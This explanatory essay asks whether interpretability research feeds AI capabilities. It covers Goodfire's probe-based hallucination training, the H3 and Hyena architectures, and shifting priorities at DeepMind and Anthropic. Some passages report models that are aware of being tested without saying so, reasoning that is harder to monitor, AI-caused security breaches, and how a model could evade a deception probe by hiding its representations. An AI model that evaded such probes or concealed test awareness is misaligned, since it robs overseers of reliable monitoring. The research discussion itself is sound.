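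Money and company culture can also link interpretability to capabilities. One reader of the essay on capabilities and alignment worried most that results that make AI look more promising would attract funding, and that the resulting competition would lead people to search for further gains. In the 2023 debates, one participant guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team felt substantial pressure to do work its colleagues found exciting, which would often mean work that improved models. Others thought the team chose its research almost freely, and that the company shaped it mainly through hiring and culture. A company also has little reason to fund the research for its diffuse benefits, because every competitor who reads the papers gets them too.

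### Targeted and exploratory research

Even if some spillover is unavoidable, researchers may be able to choose projects that have less of it. Mckernon and Shovelain think it is much safer to work out an AI system's values than its plans, because knowledge about its planning can be used to make it plan better. They also consider very narrow studies fairly safe, such as Neel Nanda's detailed account of how one network does modular arithmetic. On superposition, Hobbhahn and Chan worry less about a technique for separating the concepts in a network's activations than about a fundamental insight into transformers that lets people read the features everywhere.

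On this view, research aimed at a specific danger, such as deception, should help capability less than open-ended exploration does. One critic was pessimistic about most interpretability because it "just isn't focused enough". Someone replied that exploratory researchers want a general understanding of models and that judging them by whether they solve particular problems is unfair. The reply is fair, but the proportionality argument is also about general understanding.

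In an exploratory project that DeepMind's researchers supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it started from, to learn what training a model to reason at length teaches it. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to reconsider. The base model was decent at continuing from "Wait" but poor at judging when to go back. Venhoff and Arcuschin then let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to steer it into going back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They aimed to understand training, but their finding that the base model already has much of the skill is also useful to anyone who wants to lower the cost of teaching models to reason.

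But a targeted project can also produce a general method. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the same researchers, worked on a safety problem in which every training example contains a misleading cue, such as a hint that the model is in training. They weren't allowed to change the data, so they kept the model from learning from the cue by ablating the directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Developers who care only about performance also have misleading patterns in their data.

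A tool can also be used for purposes other than the one it was built for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The descriptions also reveal what a model has inferred about its user, such as occupation or gender, which a company could use to tailor a product. The researchers released the training code and trained versions for popular open models.

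A result's generality therefore seems to predict spillover into capabilities better than the researcher's purpose does. Everyone who builds models can use a method for reading or editing any concept in any model, but evidence that one model deceived its testers in one situation helps few people beyond those deciding whether to release it.

### New priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved towards targeted work. Google DeepMind's team announced its "pragmatic" approach in December 2025 and gave several reasons. Models had begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as awareness of being tested. Progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act in complex environments. The team had also spent much of 2024 on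 SAEs. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that stands in for a future safety problem. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they should aim to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable. Google DeepMind denies that the team changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and doesn't give capability spillover as a reason for the change.

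Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that Newton and Darwin could never have explained in advance what their discoveries would be good for. DeepMind's researchers agree that part of the field should follow curiosity, but think too many researchers already do. Another reader was reluctant to encourage curiosity, arguing that it had driven much of the progress in AI and so had helped create the danger. This objection is closer to the worry about spillovers.

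Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work, and now spends more time on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic needs to explain misbehaviour that is already happening, including attacks by its models on real computer systems. Reading activations directly is also becoming more urgent, because models are getting harder to monitor through what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The team is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

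These arguments are about what safety work needs, and they aren't evidence that either company worried about helping capabilities. The changes may still affect spillovers. Both teams are putting less effort into the complete understanding that Lucius expected to be powerful, which should make a large accidental breakthrough less likely. But they now test their methods on the problems of current models, and a method that works there is closer to use in a product than a theory about a toy network.

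Not everyone has given up on complete understanding. Cammarata, who argues that individual neurons are mostly readable, thinks the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than most of the field had feared. Researchers could study the network directly, without first training a second network to untangle it, and use AI agents to run experiments on a very large scale. If Cammarata is right, weak tools will soon no longer be a good explanation for small spillovers.

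## The case for using interpretability to train better models on purpose

The company Goodfire considers more capable models one of the goals of interpretability research, while both sides of the debate about spillovers treat them as a side effect. Goodfire wants to use knowledge of a model's internals to control what it learns in training, which the company calls intentional design. In the February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, predicts that this approach will let models learn more from less data and let developers align the training process itself. He expects one technique to do both, because a developer who can choose what a model learns can choose its skills as well as its values. This is close to the proportionality argument, except that Goodfire sees the connection as an opportunity.

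Goodfire also sells the technology. According to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with two Goodfire employees, the company offers its tools to other developers, has business customers, and raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It therefore has a financial interest in convincing safety researchers that its tools make models safer and customers that they make models better. Both claims may be true, but Goodfire ran the main experiment itself.

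### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath describes ordinary training as guess-and-check. Developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again, and they find out what the model learned only afterwards. This is difficult partly because every example teaches several things at once. In McGrath's hypothetical example, a model trained on texts that solve simple maths problems in the voice of a pirate gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

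Interpretability tools can show these lessons separately. For each example, the training procedure computes a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would change its loss. Goodfire compares this gradient with the features of an SAE, giving each feature i the score

sᵢ = average over tokens t of zᵢ(t) (dᵢ · g(t))

where dᵢ is the feature's direction, zᵢ(t) is how active the feature is on token t, and g(t) is the gradient in the residual stream at that token. Features with large scores are the ones the example affects most. For the pirate text they include maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the maths and reject the rest.

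Detecting an unwanted lesson is easier than preventing a model from learning it. McGrath writes that if developers just delete the pirate directions from the gradient, the model learns to represent pirate speech another way. He says other algorithms avoid this by not working against what the model learns from the data, and he lists several published methods as inspirations, including one that Casademunt and Juang used to keep a model from learning a misleading cue. He also concedes that developers could solve the pirate problem without interpretability, for instance by generating maths solutions in plain English.

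Goodfire has since tried a related idea on a realistic training run. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models together with their training data, described Goodfire's study of preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, on the language model Olmo. This training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred response was the harmful one. It then tested changes meant to fix the problem while keeping the other gains, which makes the safety work hard to separate from the capability work. Using the same method, Goodfire also found changes in Olmo's behavior that researchers would be unlikely to test for, including a greater willingness to write stories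 in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

### Turning a probe into a reward

Goodfire's main demonstration is about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, gets a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Reinforcement learning works best in subjects like maths and programming, where software can easily check an answer. A biography is harder to check because a person or another AI system has to look up every claim.

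Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes. They built on earlier findings that a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model writes the false claim. Their work passes one of the tests for a real contribution from interpretability, because the findings came first and the developers credit them.

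The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts asking for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemma generated about 77,000 answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted nearly 5 million claims from them and checked each by web search. It classed 65 percent as supported and 23 percent as unsupported, and left the rest undecided. The researchers then prompted Gemma to maintain each unsupported claim, correct it, or retract it with a statement of uncertainty. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15 percent of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69 percent of the retractions, which is unsurprising because a retraction doesn't need to supply the right answer.

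They used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's residual stream, mostly at layer 20 of 48. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two estimate the probability that a correction or a retraction is good. All four are small networks with their own attention, so they can take context into account. On new examples, the probe for false claims scored 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5, and the other three scored 0.88.

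In training, the model writes an answer, the first two probes pick out claims that are probably false, and the model makes 32 attempts to deal with each one. A correction earns

R = p

where p is the correction probe's estimate that it succeeded, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. A retraction earns

R = 0.65 × (q − λ)

where q is the retraction probe's estimate, and the researchers keep the part in brackets within the same range. Retractions earn less because they are easier and less useful. The penalty λ rises when retractions make up more than 40 percent of the valid attempts, and falls when they make up less. Training then favours the attempts that earned more than the average of their group.

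The need for the penalty was visible early in training. After 60 steps, the model retracted half of the false claims that the probes caught and successfully corrected fewer than 3 percent. After 360 steps, at the end of training, it retracted 36 percent and corrected about 16 percent.

A probe that recognises good corrections doesn't measure writing quality, so a copy of Gemma checks that each attempt is readable, specific and the kind of response it is supposed to be. Attempts that fail receive no reward or a small negative one. The probes also read this copy's activations as it processes text from the student, the model being trained. Training changes only the student, while the probes and the copy's weights stay frozen.

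The researchers use the probes again when the finished model runs. As the model writes, the system looks for claims estimated to be at least 70 percent likely to be false. For each one, the model writes 32 possible responses. The system finds the action that most of them take, inserts the highest-scoring response of that type into the text and lets the model continue. In one answer, the model wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then added "actually, let me check that" and gave the correct number, seven. At this stage the probes can read the trained model's own activations, so the frozen copy doesn't have to stay in memory.

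### How much the hallucinations fell

On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. The original model made about 17.5 false claims out of about 63 per answer, and the complete system left about 7.4. A false claim counts as removed if the model successfully corrects or retracts it immediately afterwards, although the reader still sees both. Retracting a true claim counts as an added error.

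The 58 percent combines three effects: the trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with, correcting a claim early prevents later mistakes, and the model corrects some of the remaining false claims. Prasad and colleagues also tested the system with parts of it removed.

| System | Fewer false claims from the start | Later mistakes prevented | False claims repaired | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
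| Original model, with probes and inserted repairs | 0% | 26% | 5% | 31% |
| Trained model alone | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Trained model, with repairs listed separately | 10% | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Trained model, with inserted repairs | 10% | 35% | 12% | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 10% | 35% | 13% | 58% |

Training made the model itself only 10 percent less prone to hallucinate. Having the probes interrupt the original model, with no reinforcement learning, produced more than half of the total reduction. Training made more difference to the repairs. Without inserted text, the original model successfully corrected or retracted 17 percent of the false claims that the probes caught, compared with 52 percent for the trained model.

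The trained model also learned to abandon true claims too easily when the probes flagged them. The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model kept more than a third of these claims, while the trained model kept almost none, presumably because the reward gives credit for corrections and retractions but never for keeping a claim. In about 3 percent of answers, this problem was severe. For example, when the model was asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real legal case, its answer denied any knowledge of the case, then continued to describe it and retract those descriptions.

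The probes chose better repairs than Gemma did using its own written scores. When the original model wrote 256 possible repairs and the probes chose among them, 34 percent of the caught claims were corrected or properly retracted, compared with 22 percent when Gemma chose by giving each repair a written score out of ten. Gemma's activations apparently contain a better judgement than it can put into a score. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's written scores as the reward, and the model began to hallucinate more. The researchers also tried fine-tuning Gemma on the data behind the correction probe, but this raised its rate of successful corrections by only about 2 to 4 percent.

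A more informative baseline would be an ordinary reward model. Developers routinely train a language model to predict a human or AI grader's judgments and use its predictions as rewards. A probe on frozen activations is a much smaller reward model. Prasad and colleagues argue that a simple probe has fewer ways to learn the wrong thing and needs less data, because the concepts already exist in the model. That is plausible, but they didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same labels, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on reading the model's internals.

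General performance changed little. Across ten standard benchmarks, the largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These tests may not have been very sensitive. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers measured 23.3 for the original model, while Google had reported 83.8. They suspect differences in the prompts and in how the software extracts and scores answers. In a blind comparison of the original and trained models' answers, Gemini chose the trained model's 50.9 percent of the time. The trained model made almost exactly as many claims per answer as the original, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less.

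Gemini supplied the training labels and also graded the results, so the model may have learned some of Gemini's mistakes without being penalized for them. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. The experiment also covers only one fairly small model, and the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts.

### What it cost

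For the first 300 training steps, computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064 for the same number of rewards, about 90 times as much. They counted only the search fees, at $35 per thousand requests. But better rewards from Gemini might have let the model learn in fewer steps, which would have reduced the difference in cost.

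The comparison leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and then graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per request, this labeling would cost roughly $58,000. With that cost included, the probes were about five or six times cheaper for this one run. The advantage grows if developers reuse the probes, because they pay for the labels only once. It would approach 90 times only if the probes stayed accurate over many runs.

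### A safety gain or a capability gain?

If fewer hallucinations count as safety, this experiment does well on Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, because hallucinations fell while benchmark scores barely moved. But the test prompts cover biography, medicine, law and academic citations, where customers would pay for accuracy. An assistant that gives a lawyer real citations instead of invented ones is more capable, regardless of its MMLU score.

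A retraction makes the model more honest about what it doesn't know but leaves the user without an answer, while a correction supplies one, which is closer to what people usually mean by capability. The reward favours corrections, although the trained model still retracted more often than it corrected. It is reasonable to call the result both a safety gain and a capability gain. The capability gain isn't an externality, because Goodfire set out to improve the model.

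The safety gain is also limited in kind. People who rely on a chatbot for medical facts are safer if it makes up fewer of them. But the researchers who worry most about advanced AI are more concerned that a model might deliberately mislead people, and a model that makes fewer factual errors could still do that.

Goodfire's method may matter more than this result, since developers could use it for anything that a probe can detect but that is expensive to check. Prasad and colleagues would like to try using it to make models less inclined to agree with whatever the user says, a common goal of alignment research. They would also like to try making code and written reasoning shorter without hurting performance, which would mainly save money.

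### Training against a detector

Many safety researchers think developers should never use interpretability tools to train models. Suppose a probe detects deception, and developers train the model to lower the probe's score. The model can do this by becoming honest, or by representing deception in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The score falls in both cases, so developers can no longer use the probe to tell whether the training worked. Some critics call such training "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

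Goodfire accepts that simple versions of the method fail like this. Its answer is the frozen copy. If x is the text the student writes, h_θ(x) the student's activations and h₀(x) those of the frozen copy, then the reward is

R = p(h₀(x)), not R = p(h_θ(x))

The reward doesn't depend on the student's own activations, so the student can raise it only by writing different text. This rules out the most direct form of evasion, rearranging those activations, but the student can still learn to write text that the probe scores too highly. Any reward model or human judge has the same weakness.

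Neither problem seems to have become serious in this experiment. Gemini, which doesn't read activations, found that the repairs had improved. The probes that grade repairs also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. The probes that look for false claims caught 62 percent of them before training and 61 percent afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because training never rewarded the model for avoiding detection. Goodfire's own summary of the paper, *Features as Rewards*, concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations.

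That conclusion may not carry over to other behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can train on a probe's signal for 360 steps without ruining the probe. It can't show that the same would hold with much more training, in a much more capable model, or for behaviour that is harder to give up than to hide. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might change the result. Hallucination is also an easy test case, since Gemini could check the claims by searching the web. Deception may have no such independent check, and developers would depend on the probe most when they lack one.

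Readers of McGrath's essay disagreed about his larger plan to choose which parts of the gradient a model learns from. One compared it to a very clever design for a perpetual motion machine. Another thought it was structurally different from penalising a model for what a detector flags. A third replied that this difference would matter only if researchers could interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the training pressure would move into the parts they don't understand.

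Goodfire proposes a second safeguard: using some interpretability tools in training and keeping others for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, while a final test before release can be slow and use much more. McGrath would, for example, use SAEs in training and AI agents that investigate a model at length for testing. He acknowledges that this is hypothetical and would need extensive testing before use on a leading model. The separation would also be incomplete if both sets of tools relied on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, because training could then make both unreliable.

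Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, defended such training in general, with qualifications, but took no position on Goodfire. He thinks that connecting a reward to a system's internal states could be very helpful in some AI designs, and gives human compassion as an example. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside a person's learned picture of the world. Yet compassion generally doesn't fade as people age. Byrnes also thinks that some ways of connecting rewards to internal states would make every problem worse, and that people need a theory to tell the good ways from the bad.

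Byrnes's example shows that a reward based on internal states doesn't always destroy the signal it depends on. But it also suggests that such a system may be unreliable, because people sometimes avoid learning about suffering so that they won't feel bad. The human system also evolved over a very long time, so the example gives AI developers little guidance on how to build one. Goodfire's experiment provides a little evidence for Byrnes's view that the details matter. It counts against banning all such training, but it is far from showing that the method is safe for a model that might be deceptive.

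### Demand from OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including Goodfire, would study its models from inside the company. Goodfire will use its own software to analyse model internals, for the stated purposes of monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked a lot like contract work, but was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability.

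OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, reportedly for at least four times the startup's valuation earlier in the year. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also from The Information, describes Altman's particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

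A high price shows that OpenAI expected the technology to be useful, but not that it works or what it works for. The security breaches suggest that OpenAI mainly wanted to understand and prevent misbehaviour, which fits the purposes it later announced. None of those purposes is to make models more capable, although a tool for debugging dangerous behaviour can also help engineers find and fix gaps in a model's skills.

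## Architectures inspired by findings about attention heads

H3 and Hyena are two architectures designed to process long texts with less compute than a transformer. Their designers borrowed from Anthropic's research on induction heads, and people cited both architectures in the 2023 debates when sceptics asked for an advance that interpretability had influenced. This is the best-documented case of a finding about a model's internals changing how people design models, and enough time has passed to assess the results.

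### How an induction head works

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, if an article has already mentioned Tim Rice, the head helps the model follow a second "Tim" with "Rice".

An attention head can easily find the earlier A, since the two tokens are the same, but copying from that position would only produce another A. The head has to copy from the position of B, and nothing about B itself indicates that it came after A. Transformers solve this with two heads in different layers:

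1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at B now records both that this token is B and that the token before it was A.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, does its work at the second A. Its query looks for a position whose previous token was A. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B, copies it and raises B's score as the next token.

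The procedure works for any A and B, even if the two never appeared together in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that it might account for most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, without changing its weights, and it lets users teach a model a task by putting examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues also think the matching can be loose, so that a head that looks for something like A and copies something like B could translate a sentence word by word.

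They presented the work as a step towards solving safety problems, partly because in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict. Any capability gains from it are therefore externalities in the full sense, unlike those from Goodfire's work on hallucinations.

### Anthropic's evidence

The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4, a model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

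Induction heads formed in the same window. The models also got better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". Models with only one layer, which can't form induction heads, never developed much in-context learning.

Matching dates don't prove that the heads were responsible. The models might have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, which would have produced induction heads and other useful things together. So the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They replaced each key kⱼ with a mixture of itself and the key before it,

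k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This "smearing" puts a trace of A into the key at B, which is what the previous-token head normally does. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

The strongest evidence came from ablating induction heads in small attention-only models, which removed almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models, where the evidence was mostly correlational, and they called the overall case for large models circumstantial. People designing new architectures needed only a weaker claim, that a model unable to do this kind of copying would probably be a poor language model.

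### What H3 took from induction heads

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. For an input uᵢ at position i, it updates its state x and computes an output y:

xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

A, B, C and D are matrices that the model learns. When the model generates text, it needs only the latest state, not a growing KV cache. In training, engineers can compute all the outputs at once as a convolution, a weighted sum of earlier inputs in which each weight depends only on how far back the input is. The fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, does this for N tokens in about N log N steps, while attention needs about N². That is roughly 10,000 steps against a million for 1,024 tokens, and a million against 4.3 billion for 65,536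 tokens. Real running times differ less because chips perform attention very efficiently.

By late 2022, SSMs worked well on audio and other signals but lagged behind transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tasks to look for what SSMs were missing, and linked these tasks to Anthropic's account of in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a special token appears once in a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads several pairs, such as `a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1`, then sees `a` and must answer `2`. Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on both tasks, including the older SSMs S4D and Gated State Spaces, and measured their accuracy in percent.

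| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

They concluded that the older SSMs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token, or compare tokens in different places. H3 adds both abilities by combining two SSMs with multiplication:

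y = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

The layer computes queries Q, keys K and values V from its input, much as attention does, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The shift SSM stores the last few inputs, and here it delays the keys by one position. The diagonal SSM can retain information for the rest of the text. The table traces the recall example through the part of the layer that handles the key a.

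| Step | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key signal for a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by the value | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the diagonal SSM | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Query signal for a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

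The shift does the job of the previous-token head, since it carries the information that an a came before the 2 to the 2's position. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how a two-layer attention model solves the same puzzle, credit Anthropic's construction, and note that the model's first layer approximates this shift. So the influence seems to go beyond the choice of puzzle. They took the multiplications from linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less compute.

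The H3 paper clearly came after the finding about attention heads and credits it. It is less clear whether the borrowed idea improved language models. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text, including hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers. A transformer of the same size had a perplexity of 20.6.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
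|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 was 3 points better than the older design and nearly matched the transformer. With two attention layers, its advantage over the older design shrank to 0.2 points, presumably because those layers could do the recall that the older design lacked. Only the hybrids beat the transformer, and most of their improvement came from adding attention layers, an idea already used in work on Gated State Spaces.

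The larger experiments all used hybrids. The biggest, with 2.7 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of text, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a small H3 model without attention averaged 40.4, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo and 53.9 for the hybrid. Some of the project's success came from FlashConv, software that sped up SSM training. Fu and colleagues based it on earlier work on fast attention.

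### Hyena's harder tests

Hyena's designers wanted to do without attention layers entirely. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 into a chain of any number of steps:

zₙ₊₁ = xₙ ⊙ (hₙ ∗ zₙ)

The chain starts from the values. At each step, convolution (∗) with a long filter hₙ spreads information along the text, and xₙ, which the layer computes from its input, sets how much of the result to keep at each position. H3 is the version with two steps.

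Poli and colleagues describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes them as saying that the project wouldn't have been possible without such research. They also made the tests harder by using longer sequences and more kinds of token. A recall puzzle with ten possible tokens shows whether a design can do recall at all, while the harder versions reveal differences between designs that pass. They used these tests to compare several ways of building the filters.

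This is a diagnostic use of interpretability. Training a two-layer model on puzzles takes very little compute compared with training a real language model, but it is useful only if the puzzles predict performance on real text. In the experiments, designs ranked in the same order on the puzzles as on the Pile.

With 355 million parameters, Hyena nearly matched the perplexity of a GPT-style transformer (9.2 against 9.1) while using about 20 percent less training compute. Its layers ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on texts of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but they were slower on short texts. In one recall test with 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2 percent of cases correctly, while the other attention-free designs scored below 3 percent.

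### Why recall still failed on real text

Later in 2023, a team that included two of Hyena's designers found that its advantage did not hold against a stronger transformer. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models on the same data and compared the new designs with a transformer modelled on Meta's Llama. They separately scored the tokens that probably needed recall, which were those completing a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text but was rare in training, such as "Rice" in the second "Tim Rice". The table gives perplexities for models of about 360 million parameters, including RWKV, another attention-free design.

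| Model | All tokens | Tokens that need recall | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

The tokens that needed recall made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between these designs and the transformer. On those tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model twenty times its size.

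This was surprising because H3 and Hyena had solved the recall puzzles almost perfectly. But each puzzle tested only one recall, always at the end, and usually used a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable distances, so Arora and colleagues proposed multi-query associative recall. For example, the model might read A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, then A, C, F, E and B, and have to answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

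In this example, the second A comes ten positions after the first, and the second C comes eight positions after the first. Attention handles both easily because it compares the tokens themselves. Hyena and H3 apply the same filters to every text, and a filter that looks back ten positions doesn't help find a match eight positions back. In tests with up to 512 tokens, attention solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. The convolution designs needed vectors at least as long as the text to get above 90 percent accuracy.

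Arora and colleagues then tested whether recall was the cause. They added attention to three layers of a simple convolution model with a perplexity of 11.01, but only for selected tokens. When they selected tokens that had already appeared in the text, perplexity fell to 9.54, almost as low as the transformer's. Selecting tokens at random raised it to 12.94, although random selection helped a little in a smaller model. With attention for every token in those three layers, the model reached 8.59 and beat the transformer while using less compute.

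Arora and colleagues provide much better evidence of cause than the H3 or Hyena papers, but their evidence is about recall, not induction heads. They found the weakness by sorting prediction errors, which doesn't require looking inside a model. Recall puzzles are also decades older than transformers, and they trace the idea to memory research from 1969. Anthropic contributed a reason to think that these puzzles measure something important about language models. People working on attention-free designs would probably have noticed the problem anyway, since users often ask a model to repeat a name or a number from earlier in a document, but Anthropic's paper may have helped them notice it sooner.

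### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot published a hybrid with a stronger claim to have outperformed full attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a hybrid model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, to a full-attention version trained in the same way. The hybrid performed better across the paper's evaluations, needed up to 75 percent less KV cache and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

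Three out of every four layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. These layers store associations between keys and values in a matrix of fixed size. Plain linear attention only ever adds to the matrix, so if a text first says that someone lives in Beijing and later that the person has moved to Shanghai, the model may retrieve a blend of the two. Moonshot's layers first look up what the matrix already holds for the current key, and then correct it. If the old value is r and the new one is v, the result is

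(1 − β) r + β v

When β is 1, the new value completely replaces the old one, and when it is 0, nothing changes. This correction is called the delta rule. The layers also let parts of the matrix fade at different rates, so old information doesn't crowd out new information.

Moonshot's researchers trained two-layer models on multi-query associative recall and two other puzzles, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Kimi Delta Attention was the most accurate, and it learned the recall task faster than Gated DeltaNet, the design it extends. Mamba2, a state-space model, failed all three. *Kimi Linear* justifies the recall test on the grounds that its results correlate closely with performance on language. The paper also says the model keeps some full-attention layers because long-context retrieval is the main weakness of pure linear attention.

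However, the paper doesn't say that the test led to a design change. Moonshot chose the proportion of full attention by training small language models and weighing quality against inference efficiency.

| Layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

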